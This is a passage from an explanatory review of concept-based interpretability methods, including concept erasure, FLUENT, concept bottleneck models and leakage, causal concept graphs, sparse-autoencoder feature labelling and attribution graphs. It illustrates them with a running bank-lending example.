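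Erasing a concept is difficult when its direction overlaps with those of other concepts. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (3, 4), and "harbour" has the direction (1, 0) and "boat" the direction (0.6, 0.8). A concept's strength is the dot product of the embedding and the concept's direction, which gives 3 for "harbour" and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for "boat". Setting the first number to 0 erases "harbour", but it also reduces "boat" to 3.2. The researchers' method instead finds the closest embedding that has a strength of 0 for "harbour" and still has 5 for "boat". Here that is (0, 6.25), which is longer than the original embedding. An embedding with many erased concepts may be unlike that of any real picture, so the head's response to it may mean little.

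The number of possible sets is another problem. To prove that "harbour" is enough whatever happens to 299 other concepts, a program would have to try 2²⁹⁹ combinations. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one trial by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the head's output from its original answer to a different one. Under this assumption, if the head gives its original answer when every concept except "harbour" is erased, it will also give that answer when fewer concepts are erased and "harbour" is kept.

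They tested the assumption by adding up to ten random concepts, one at a time, to sets of concepts that had preserved the answer. Across eight groups of pictures, the answer stayed the same between 53% and 99% of the time, which they consider good enough in practice. The lowest figure was for pictures of rivers that a network had mistaken for farmland. "Harbour was enough" therefore means that harbour preserved the answer when every other concept in the vocabulary was erased. It may not have been enough in the original picture.

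For sets whose erasure changes the answer, the researchers prove that their definition doesn't depend on the assumption, but one of their search procedures still does. It shrinks a set by removing one concept at a time, and stops when removing any one concept would leave a set whose erasure doesn't change the answer. Suppose that erasing A, B and C together changes the answer, erasing any two of them doesn't, and erasing A alone does. The procedure will stop at all three and miss the shorter explanation, A alone.

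The experiments used five classifiers, which sorted either photographs of animals and objects or satellite images. A single picture can have a great many explanations. For one network's pictures of cars, one search found about 1,600 sets of concepts per picture that changed the network's answer when erased. But most of these sets applied to only a few pictures. In each of the four groups described in most detail, five explanations or fewer were enough to cover every picture, at least with the best erasure method for that group. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more pictures than longer ones.

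Some of the explanations that covered the most pictures were odd. For satellite images of annual crops, the top five included "fairy" and "coal". For ships, one explanation combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The researchers had a language model judge which words were relevant to each group, and many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant words.

Canizales and colleagues treat such words as a sign that a network relies on accidental features of its training pictures. That may be true of "water" in pictures of ships, but it is harder to believe of "fairy" in pictures of farmland. The direction that CLIP associates with "fairy" may overlap with some texture that is common in satellite images of fields and for which the vocabulary has no better word. An engineer could look at the pictures in which "fairy" is strongest and see what they have in common, but a user who only receives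 the word can't.

### Is the list long enough?

The search for preconditions reveals gaps in a vocabulary one question at a time. Canizales and colleagues propose testing the vocabulary on a whole collection of pictures by erasing every concept it names and counting how often the network's classification changes. The vocabulary passes at level α if the classification changes for at least a share α of the pictures. If most classifications stay the same, the network must be using something that the vocabulary doesn't describe.

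Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. With the researchers' method, erasing 300 words can remove up to 300 of the 512 dimensions in CLIP's space, and losing that much of the embedding might change the answer whatever the words meant. Erasing 1,500 words may leave nothing. Erasing 300 random directions for comparison would show whether the answer changes just as often.

The coverage results include only pictures that the full vocabulary could explain, so "every picture" leaves out the rest. The researchers also had to abandon one erasure method for VGG19 because it often changed the model's answer even when set to erase nothing. Anyone who explains a system by erasing concepts should first check that erasing nothing leaves the answer unchanged.

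### Choosing among the experts' rules

A list of concepts doesn't show a user how the concepts combine. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), experts write the combinations down as rules. In the main example, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on those legs. The paper's program, FLUENT, picks the rule that best fits a picture, allowing for how often its classifiers make mistakes.

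FLUENT scores each rule by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the probability that the image classifier would have given its answer if the picture really showed the rule's kind of bee. The second is the probability that the concepts satisfy the rule and that the concept classifiers would have given their reports. FLUENT's confidence in a rule is that rule's score divided by the total for all the rules.

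A simplified version has two rules. Green bees are green and not fuzzy, and hairy-leg bees are fuzzy and not green. Each concept is present in half of all bees. The classifier for "green" is right 90% of the time and the one for "fuzzy" only 60%. For one picture, both classifiers output "present", so one must be wrong. The concept part of the score is (0.5 × 0.9) × (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.09 for the green rule and (0.5 × 0.1) × (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.015 for the hairy-leg rule. In this example, the image classifier correctly labels 95% of green bees and 90% of hairy-leg bees.

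| Image classifier's answer | Green rule | Hairy-leg rule | FLUENT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green bee | 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.0855 | 0.10 × 0.015 = 0.0015 | Green, confidence 0.98 |
| Hairy-leg bee | 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045 | 0.90 × 0.015 = 0.0135 | Hairy-leg, confidence 0.75 |

The reports about green and fuzzy are the same in both rows, and they favour the green rule. But when the image classifier's answer is "hairy-leg bee", FLUENT's explanation is that the bee is fuzzy and not green, because the classifier's answer partly determines which explanation FLUENT gives.

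FLUENT also shows users what the words mean. For a concept the rule requires, it blacks out each patch of the picture in turn and highlights the one whose removal most reduces the concept classifier's score. For a concept the rule excludes, such as dense leg hair, it finds a similar picture that has the concept and highlights the concept there.

Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 pretrained image networks. On artificial pictures with 16 concepts and six rules, FLUENT gave the correct rule 96.7% of the time with the best network. Accurate labelling did not guarantee the correct rule. Two versions of one network both labelled more than 94% of the pictures correctly, but FLUENT gave the correct rule for 93.7% of the pictures with the first version and 54.0% with the second. The concept classifiers were right 93.3% of the time for the first version and 56.9% for the second.

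With one of the weaker networks, the image classifier labelled only 39.0% of the artificial pictures correctly, while FLUENT's rules pointed to the correct label for 85.3%. FLUENT doesn't change the classifier's answer, so for at least 46% of the pictures it gave the user a wrong answer together with a rule that pointed to the correct one. The rules' higher accuracy would be a success if FLUENT were meant to identify pictures.

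On photographs of bees, the rules FLUENT chose pointed to the wrong kind of bee more often than the image classifier did for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. Each kind of bee had only one rule, so a program that looked up the rule for the classifier's answer would have chosen the correct rule more often than FLUENT did. One network's classifier was right 99.7% of the time, but FLUENT's rule was right only 85.8% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.967. Mirhaji and colleagues warn against using these confidence values to decide which explanations to show.

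Even the bee figures may be too favorable. The researchers estimated the error rates partly from the test photographs. They also assumed that every bee showed all the features typical of its kind, without checking which were visible in each photograph. FLUENT itself assumes that exactly one rule fits every picture, so it will choose a bee rule even for a wasp.

Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. If the rule is right, it can still teach a beginner how experts tell bees apart, though the researchers have not yet tested this with users. The rule can also help someone check the classifier's answer. If the concepts in a picture fit the rule for a different bee, an entomologist should take another look. This check would work better if the program left the classifier's answer out of the score, so that the answer couldn't influence the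 choice of rule.

A bank could use its lending handbook in the same way. Suppose the handbook allows a refusal only when an applicant has an unsteady job or high debt. The network trained on bank statements refuses a woman with a permanent job on commission and no debts, because her pay dates are irregular. Neither reason in the handbook applies to her, so a loan officer can see that something is wrong with the decision and overrule it. But the officer can't learn from the handbook that the pay dates caused the refusal, or that the network will refuse the next applicant who is paid on commission.

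## Building the system to decide through named concepts

A bank that is willing to retrain its network need not translate it afterwards. It can choose the concepts first, train one part of the network to detect them, and let the part that decides see nothing else. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. One part of the model, g, turns the input x into a score for each concept, and another part, f, turns those scores into the output:

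ŷ = f(g(x)).

In the main example, a model grades the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays. It first estimates ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and then uses a function f to compute the grade from those estimates. To check whether the narrow joint space mattered, a doctor can change that estimate and run f again. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) points out that f can be a simple formula or another neural network. If f is a network, the doctor can still test changes but can't read the rule that produces the grade.

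Koh and colleagues trained their models in three ways. An *independent* model learns f from the true concept labels, separately from g. A *sequential* model learns g first and then learns f from g's estimates. A *joint* model learns both at once by minimizing the error in the output plus λ times the error in the concepts, so when λ is small, its concept estimates can depart from the labels if that improves the output. Besides the X-rays, the researchers used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, such as wing colour.

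| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade (scale 0 to 3) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck cost nothing on the X-rays, but on the birds it added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points of error.

When the researchers corrected two of the ten X-ray estimates to the true values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They took these values from the dataset's labels, so corrections by real doctors, who make mistakes and tire of checking, might help less. One joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse after corrections, because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

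This kind of correction fixes one case but doesn't change the model. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows users which words it relies on and lets them change the weights, so their corrections also apply to later emails. A bank could give its officers the same control if f were a simple weighted sum.

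Correcting a concept's score changes only the model's estimate, not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the swelling score could make the predicted grade more accurate, but reducing the swelling wouldn't improve the patient's arthritis.

### When a score carries more than its name

Suppose the bank trains a joint model with a single concept, "steady job". Of 100 past applicants, 50 had steady jobs, and 30 of those also had savings. The bank wants to lend to exactly those 30. Savings are not a named concept, but they appear in the bank statements, and training can hide information about them in the job score. Here f approves anyone whose job score is at least 0.8.

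| Applicants | Job score | Decision | Decision with the true value, 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with a steady job and savings | 0.9 | approve | approve |
| 20 with a steady job, no savings | 0.6 | refuse | approve |
| 50 without a steady job | 0.1 | refuse | refuse |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "steady job", the system gets both the concept and the decision right for all 100 applicants. But the 20 in the middle row will hear that their jobs aren't steady enough, when the real reason is that they have no savings. This is *concept leakage*, in which a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't cover.

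One way to detect leakage is to compare the model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. The best rule based only on jobs approves all 50 applicants with steady jobs and is right for 80 of the 100 applicants. The model is right for all 100, so it must be using information other than whether applicants have steady jobs.

Another test replaces the scores with the true values, which here lowers the accuracy from 100% to 80%. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) plots accuracy as more groups of concepts are corrected, and treats a steady rise as a sign of little leakage. A fall is stronger evidence of leakage than a rise is of its absence, because correcting real mistakes can raise accuracy by more than leakage lowers it.

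Researchers also measure leakage directly. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines *task leakage* as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the correct output and I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. In the example, the truth about jobs gives 0.40 bits about the right decision and the score gives 0.88. (One bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) In *inter-concept leakage*, a concept's score carries extra information about other concepts, for example if the job score also reflected debt.

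A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model decides through its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and only 0.002 for a version called ECBM. But ECBM predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, so the concepts explain nothing about the output. Anyone who measures leakage should also check that changing the concepts changes the output.

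Rounding every score to 0 or 1 stops the leak in the bank's example but causes the 20 wrong decisions. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* likewise found that models with yes-or-no concepts leak little but start out much less accurate, and improve slowly when people correct only a few concepts. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports an earlier finding that yes-or-no concepts leak significantly more. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because a yes-or-no concept that always matches the truth carries no other information, so such concepts can leak only through their mistakes.

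The better repair is to name the missing concept, here savings. If nobody knows what is missing, a builder may instead let the model carry information outside the named concepts. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) represents each concept by two lists of numbers, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent, and correcting the concept switches between them. These models respond well to corrections. But both lists depend on the input, so either could contain information about savings, and *Measuring What Matters* found nearly twice as much task leakage in this design (0.098) as in the ordinary design. Hybrid models, which add unnamed variables alongside the concepts, were accurate until people corrected several concepts, and then did worse than the ordinary design.

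### Putting arrows between the concepts

An ordinary concept bottleneck treats concepts as independent, so if an officer changes "no steady job" to "steady job", the income score stays the same. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the explanations can also mislead: a lung cancer diagnosis that cites both "smoker" and "cough" might suggest that coughing less would lower the risk.

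They arrange the concepts in a causal graph of the world:

1. A neural network reads the input and estimates a background term for each concept.
2. The model predicts the concepts that have no causes in the graph from their background terms.
3. It computes every other concept, and finally the output, as a weighted sum of its direct causes. The weights come from that variable's own background term, so they differ from one input to the next.

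An algorithm first proposes the graph's arrows from data, and a large language model then decides those the data leave open. For one published network with 17 true arrows, using data alone led to 17 mistakes, and the language model cut these to 7. For a weather-forecasting network with 66 arrows, data alone led to 22 mistakes, and the language model didn't reduce the number. These test networks date from 1988 to 2005, so the language model may have read about them, and a bank should expect more mistakes on its own data.

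*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph for a different purpose, to describe how the model reasons, whether or not the world works that way. The model learns this graph during training. The graph could correctly show, for instance, that the model infers smoking from lung cancer. In the paper's graph for a collection of celebrity photographs, "attractive" helps determine "wearing lipstick", but in one of its counterfactual examples, putting on lipstick turns a "not attractive" person into an "attractive" one. Changing a concept by intervention can't affect that concept's causes, so the graph and the counterfactual presumably come from different trained models. Each model's graph may accurately describe its reasoning, but neither graph shows how lipstick affects attractiveness in the real world.

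De Felice and colleagues' graph therefore suits an applicant who is thinking of taking a job, and Dominici and colleagues' suits an auditor of the lender's system. (Arrows can also stand for meaning. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), switching off "animal" also switches off "dog", which avoids contradictions but says nothing about causes.)

Both kinds of graph let a correction to one concept spread to others. On the celebrity photographs, seven corrections raised the accuracy of Dominici and colleagues' model by about 15 percentage points on the uncorrected attributes. De Felice and colleagues tested theirs on coloured digits, where all the odd digits were green in training but all the even ones were green in the test. Every model, including theirs, failed to tell odd from even. Once the researchers supplied the true digit, their model was correct about 90% of the time, more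 often than any of the others, because the language model had removed the arrow from colour to oddness.

### Is a correction an intervention?

Both teams treat a correction like do(X = x), so when an officer changes "low income" to "high income", the job score stays the same. But the officer is reporting what the applicant's income was all along, not raising it. The correction is also evidence about the applicant's job, since people with high incomes more often have steady jobs.

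Another design, the stochastic concept bottleneck model, uses more of the evidence by updating every concept that tends to vary with the corrected one. De Felice and colleagues object that some of these correlations are accidents of the training data, and the green digits show how badly a model can go wrong by relying on them. The choice therefore depends on how confident the builder is that the correlations will hold in use. But if the question is what would happen if someone took a job, only do() gives the right answer.

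Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, combine the graph with the network's prediction from the input. Suppose an officer corrects "steady job" to yes. Based on the statements, the network still gives a high income a probability of 0.2, while the graph gives it 0.9 when "steady job" is set to yes. In the simplest version of their method, the model multiplies the two probabilities for each outcome, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a high income and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 against. Rescaling these results to add up to 1 gives a high income a probability of 0.69. A weight controls how much each source counts.

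In tests on five datasets, this model did about as well as its rivals on ordinary inputs. When the researchers distorted the inputs or changed misleading correlations, it did substantially better than its rivals after corrections. The method assumes that someone knows the graph, that the concepts have no hidden common causes, and that the concepts contain all the information the input has about the output. The last assumption fails in the example of the bank that left savings out of its concepts.

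### Blocking a path

A causal graph also offers a way to remove an unfair influence. De Felice and colleagues invented a casting decision in which a manager favours attractive applicants. Attractiveness affects whether an applicant counts as qualified, which affects who gets hired. When they fixed "qualified" at one value, changing "attractive" no longer affected hiring in their model. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model whose output is a linear function of the concepts, the same step raised the effect from 12.3% to 21.9%, because every concept has its own direct link to the output.

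The zero follows from the design, because the graph contains no other path between the two concepts. It applies only to the concept's score. The photograph still feeds the background term for "hired", which sets the weights in the final step, so visible attractiveness could influence the decision without passing through the attractiveness concept.

### What the design costs

De Felice and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that the background terms do carry unnamed information.

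| Test | Ordinary network | Ordinary bottleneck, linear f | With causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 75.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Bird photographs | 60.3% | 56.8% | 58.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 80.0% | 76.6% | 80.5% |
| Simulated lung patients | 71.0% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| The same patients, some concepts removed | 71.0% | 56.0% | 70.8% |

In the last row, the ordinary bottleneck loses 15 points when some of its concepts are removed, as it should if it decides through them. The causal version loses almost nothing. The researchers count this as a strength because the background terms pass on what the concepts leave out. But this is a problem for someone who has to explain the decisions, because the accuracy these models recover may partly come from information that no named concept covers.

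The other drawback is that every training example needs a correct value for every concept. But on the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues therefore suggest that extra labels may be worth collecting where it is harder to find new patients than to get a doctor's time.

De Felice and colleagues avoided hand labelling for the chest X-rays, which came with only one label each. A language model listed the concepts, and a model like CLIP labelled the images with them. The final accuracy was good, but there were no doctor's labels to check the concepts against, so they may not mean what a doctor would take them to mean.

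### Adapting a network that already exists

Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, then training with concept labels. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, leave the trained network frozen and attach a wrapper to its last internal layer. The wrapper converts that layer's activations into one vector per concept and computes its own output from those vectors. A vector's length shows whether the concept is present. Its direction can encode how the concept is present, but could also carry information that no concept names. They apply the method to an aircraft following another, a simulated racing car and the bird photographs.

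Training rewards the wrapper for meeting three conditions:

- *Sufficiency:* the separate contributions of the concepts that are present add up to the correct output.
- *Independence:* the contributions of all the concepts add up to the total effect, so no concept changes what another one does.
- *Necessity:* if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one for a case where it is present doesn't change the output.

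Independence rules out some sensible policies, such as counting debt only against people without steady jobs. Necessity is a bigger problem for counterfactual explanations. Taken literally, it penalizes the wrapper whenever giving a steady job to an applicant without one would turn a refusal into an approval. That penalty may suit a pilot who wants to know which of the current manoeuvres explains a turn. But refused applicants most want to ask whether a change, such as getting a steady job, would have got them approved, and the penalty would train the system to answer "no".

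The wrapper's explanation describes the system in use only if the wrapper's output replaces the original network's. If the bank still decides with the original network and uses the wrapper only to supply reasons, the wrapper is another surrogate.

A general-purpose model can serve as the frozen part when the task is narrow and experts already agree on which concepts determine the answer, as they do for grading arthritis. A bank could have a language model read the statements, score a dozen named concepts, and pass only those scores to a short formula that makes the decision. The approach doesn't suit a chatbot, because no fixed list of concepts would cover everything people ask it.

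### Interpretable models or explained black boxes

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can interpret, not black boxes with explanations added later. Dominici and colleagues cite one of her reasons, that a surrogate can match a system's outputs but reach them by a different route. Another reason is that a network that never had to learn a concept may not contain it in a recoverable form. When Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to look for the bird attributes inside an ordinary network, they got 9% of them wrong, compared with 3% in the bottleneck models.

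One reply is that the objection to surrogates doesn't apply to every after-the-fact explanation. Bjøru and colleagues, for example, tested the original network rather than a surrogate.

Defenders of black boxes also argue that they are more accurate. Barbiero and colleagues answer that interpretable models now perform comparably. That is true for the knee X-rays but not for the birds. When models with background terms or long vectors do match black boxes, leakage may be part of the reason. A lender can reasonably accept some loss of accuracy, because if its network predicts repayment better than any list of named concepts can, some of its refusals rest on facts that nobody has identified and that neither the applicant nor a regulator can challenge.

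The strongest objection to relying on design alone is that a score can measure something other than what its name says. Labels keep a model from swapping "pedestrian" and "red light", but they didn't keep savings out of the bank's job score. Dominici and colleagues are right that a model which decides through its own graph needs no surrogate, but the bank would still have to check what its scores measure. Otherwise, it could wrongly tell 20 people with permanent contracts that their jobs aren't steady.

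## Finding or making words for what a model has learned

A chatbot doesn't compute its answers from a short list of concepts, so people can't explain it by reading off concept scores. They can instead find out what it has learned and then look for words to describe that. If no familiar word or phrase fits, they have to coin a word or teach the concept in some other way.

### Labels for learned features

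Single units are a poor place to start because they often mix concepts. Researchers look instead for *learned features*, internal variables that each appear to stand for one thing. A common way to find them is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activity from a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), training minimizes

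‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …),

where x is the layer's activity and x̂ is the rebuilt version. The h's are the strengths of the features, which are never negative, and λ sets the cost of using them.

Suppose two units in the bank-statement network have activities of 8 and 6. Rebuilding them with one feature per unit takes strengths of 8 and 6, which gives a penalty of 14λ. A single feature that points in the direction (0.8, 0.6) can rebuild both with a strength of 10, which gives a penalty of 10λ. If the pattern is common, training will tend to produce the single feature. The formula doesn't refer to human concepts, so the feature starts out without a name.

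A large model can have millions of features, so researchers usually have language models write the labels. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the standard procedure:

1. Run the model on 50,000 fragments of text, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Record how active the feature is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activity, give five of them to GPT-4, and ask it to describe when the feature is active.
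3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 with five other high-activity fragments and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activity at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. This is the label's score.

A description of a feature based only on its strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore draws ten documents from the feature's whole range of activity. A language model describes the feature in at most 20 words, then predicts how active it is in 50 documents. The score measures whether the model ranks those documents correctly.

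The score also depends on which inactive examples the test includes. Random text is easy to rule out, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds passages in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a language model writes some prompts that the label should cover and others that fall just outside it. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of covered prompts that activate the feature and the share of near misses that don't.

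The bank's "unsteady job" unit, which really responded to irregular pay dates, shows how much the score depends on which applicants with steady jobs are used in the test. The unit was active for 68% of the applicants with unsteady jobs and inactive for 96% of those with steady ones. The harmonic mean of these two figures is about 0.80, which looks respectable. If the test instead uses near misses, in this case permanent employees on commission, the unit is active for all of them and the score drops to 0.

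Some researchers also screen out features that are hard to name. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model reject features that activate on passages with unrelated meanings, and warns it about vague labels such as "things" or "important words". This keeps bad labels away from users, but the features that pass are the easiest to name, so we can't tell from them how much of the model's computation people could name.

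As with the bank's unit, even an accurate label doesn't show how a feature affects the output, so *From Input to Output* gives each feature a second description that covers its effect.

### When two labels fit equally well

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) labels units in image networks with combinations of words, such as "(cat and white) or dog". The user supplies any list of words, and a segmentation model marks where each concept appears by assigning each pixel of a picture to one of them. A search then finds the combination of up to three concepts that best matches the areas where a unit is active. It scores each match by dividing the number of pixels in both areas by the number in at least one.

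Earlier methods needed people to mark the concepts by hand. La Rosa and Gilpin compared automatic marks with human ones on 512 units of a scene-recognition network, and the automatic marks gave labels that fitted about as well. Neither kind of label fitted closely, though. For the highest activity, the average overlap was 0.079 with automatic marks and 0.070 with human ones, and only about a fifth of the active area lay inside the regions that the label named.

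The two methods also often chose different words, agreeing on 56% of the concepts for the highest activity. Human marks gave one unit the label "CD player" and automatic marks gave it "video player", though both probably refer to the same kind of media player. The researchers counted such differences in granularity in 12% of the concepts. In a third of these cases (4% of all concepts), a dictionary of word relations supplied a broader term that covered both labels. The other 8% were pairs that nearly always appear together, such as "mountain" and "hill". They included "traffic light" and "road", which differ in more than how specific they are.

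A near-miss test can help to choose how general a label should be. If the unit is active for both CD players and video players, "media player" is a better label than "CD player", which would lead a user to expect no response to a video player.

A label can also be too general. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 people to rate labels from 1 to 5, including some for a network that identifies bird species. Labels from a fixed vocabulary that included "bird" but no species scored 3.83 for matching the pictures and 2.59 for relevance to the task. Labels from a word list made for the task scored 3.32 and 4.30. "Bird" is nearly always correct for such pictures but can't explain why the network chose one species over another.

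Users can improve the word list. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list had no word for them, so the unit was labeled "trade name, brand name". Adding the missing words produced a better match. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that such changes keep the label faithful, because the search discards any suggestion that fits worse than the existing words. But a user who tries enough words on the same pictures will eventually find one that fits better by luck, so the new label needs to be tested on other pictures.

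### Causal graphs with human-written names

Labels for individual features don't show how the features combine to produce an answer. An *attribution graph* shows this for a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for a small 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

A language model's layers do two kinds of work. Attention moves information from one token's position to another, and *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs) process the information at each position. The method goes as follows:

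1. Train a *transcoder*, a network that imitates the MLPs but uses learned features, most of them inactive at any moment. The largest had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLPs. For the chosen prompt, add back the difference between the real and the imitated output as an *error node*, and freeze the attention patterns. The result now matches the original model's output exactly.
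3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to the later features it affects. The arrow's weight is the first feature's activity times the strength of the connection.
4. Remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.
5. Have people read the passages in which the remaining features are active, name the features, and group those that play the same part.

The graph is a structural causal model of the computation on one prompt, since each feature's input is the sum of its incoming arrows. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the error terms are specific to the input, so a question about a different prompt needs a new graph.

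For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Features for a 6 and a 9 in the last place favour answers that end in 5, while others favour answers around 92. Together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91. Adding 6 to 6 should give a last digit of 2, so the graph doesn't account for everything.

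The names given to groups of features depend on the prompt and may be badly wrong for another one. The small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers treat them as one because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. In another graph, the group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy".

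Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable, and they found no automatic way of grouping features that was good enough for all their cases. Later work tries to reduce this manual work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by clustering, and *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions. But when *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the graphs to a model that also processes images, human experts still worked out the final version. Anthropic has released software for making the graphs, and Neuronpedia hosts replications by researchers from several organizations.

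### What the graphs leave out

Without the error nodes and frozen attention, the small model's transcoder version chose the same next token as the original for only half the test prompts. The researchers had left out easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident.

Error nodes restore the correct output but explain nothing, because they have no incoming arrows. Ameisen and colleagues report that features and input tokens account for 80% of the most important inputs to the graph's nodes. They can trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt, and the other 39% starts at error nodes. The 61% is lower than the 80% because gaps accumulate along a path. If each of two steps is 80% explained, the whole path is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% explained.

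Making the graph readable loses more information. For one prompt, cutting it from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the first figure from 87% to 70%. The diagrams with human-written names are even smaller and often omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that respond to maths problems. The researchers did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

The graphs also don't explain why attention moved information between tokens, only what information it moved. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph wouldn't show.

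Finally, the transcoder may reach the same output as the original model through different steps. In one example, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over many layers, while the main version collapsed these steps into one. The researchers checked the graphs by changing features in the original model. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature affects another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effects, but the discrepancies between the transcoder and the original model grew large over many layers.

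An engineer can use such a graph to decide what to test next. For a user, "these features contributed to the answer" is a fair summary, but "this is how the model reached its answer" is too strong.

### Do people need new words?

Some names in these graphs, such as "_6 + _9", are not ordinary words. The longer phrase "active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" can replace this one. If a phrase can always replace such a name, we may not need new words.

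Hewitt and colleagues argue that we need new words for what models have learned. They concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but say that the description may be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form words such as "houseboat" or "courthouse". A useful word is also neither too specific, like a word for one exact arrangement of chairs, nor too general, like "thing".

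They also think a new word, or *neologism*, protects researchers from seeing what they hope to see. They would call the "sentiment neuron" *sentiment*ₘ, with the *m* standing for "machine", so that nobody mistakes it for the human concept. They doubt that a complete map of a model's circuits would make words unnecessary. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still don't understand the worm.

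*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* concedes that long descriptions in existing words may be possible, which makes its conclusion weaker than its title. If so, existing words can suffice for understanding, and the case for new ones rests on convenience. Convenience matters to people who discuss the same concept every day.

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that a system may compute in any way, but should explain itself in symbols that already mean something to the user. They see little reason to expect the abstractions a system forms to match human ones. Pictures and videos alone would not be enough, because they would leave people too much to interpret.

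Kambhampati and colleagues expect the initial vocabulary to be incomplete. When the system detects a gap, it should work with the user to fill it, for example by highlighting the part of a scene it has no word for. The user then supplies the concept and some examples. They call the whole process *vocabulary reconciliation*, which also includes correcting cases where the person and the system use the same word differently.

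The two positions agree that systems and people divide up the world differently and that their shared vocabulary has to grow. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a system with superhuman abilities may need concepts its users lack. The system would then have to teach users those concepts, perhaps with methods from tutoring software. Hewitt and colleagues add that a new concept must be one the learner can grasp.

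When a familiar word nearly fits, Kambhampati and colleagues would use it and correct its meaning where necessary, whereas Hewitt and colleagues would coin a new one so that nobody assumes the meanings match. The better choice depends on the audience. The bank's refused applicant will hear only one explanation, and she can understand "your pay dates were irregular" without learning a new word. Loan officers who see the pattern every day might well want a word for it, and "unsteady" would mislead them because they already use it for something else.

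### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add new words to a language model's own vocabulary. In a language model, each token has its own embedding, or list of numbers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Add a new word, and copy its starting embedding from an existing word that has nothing to do with the concept.
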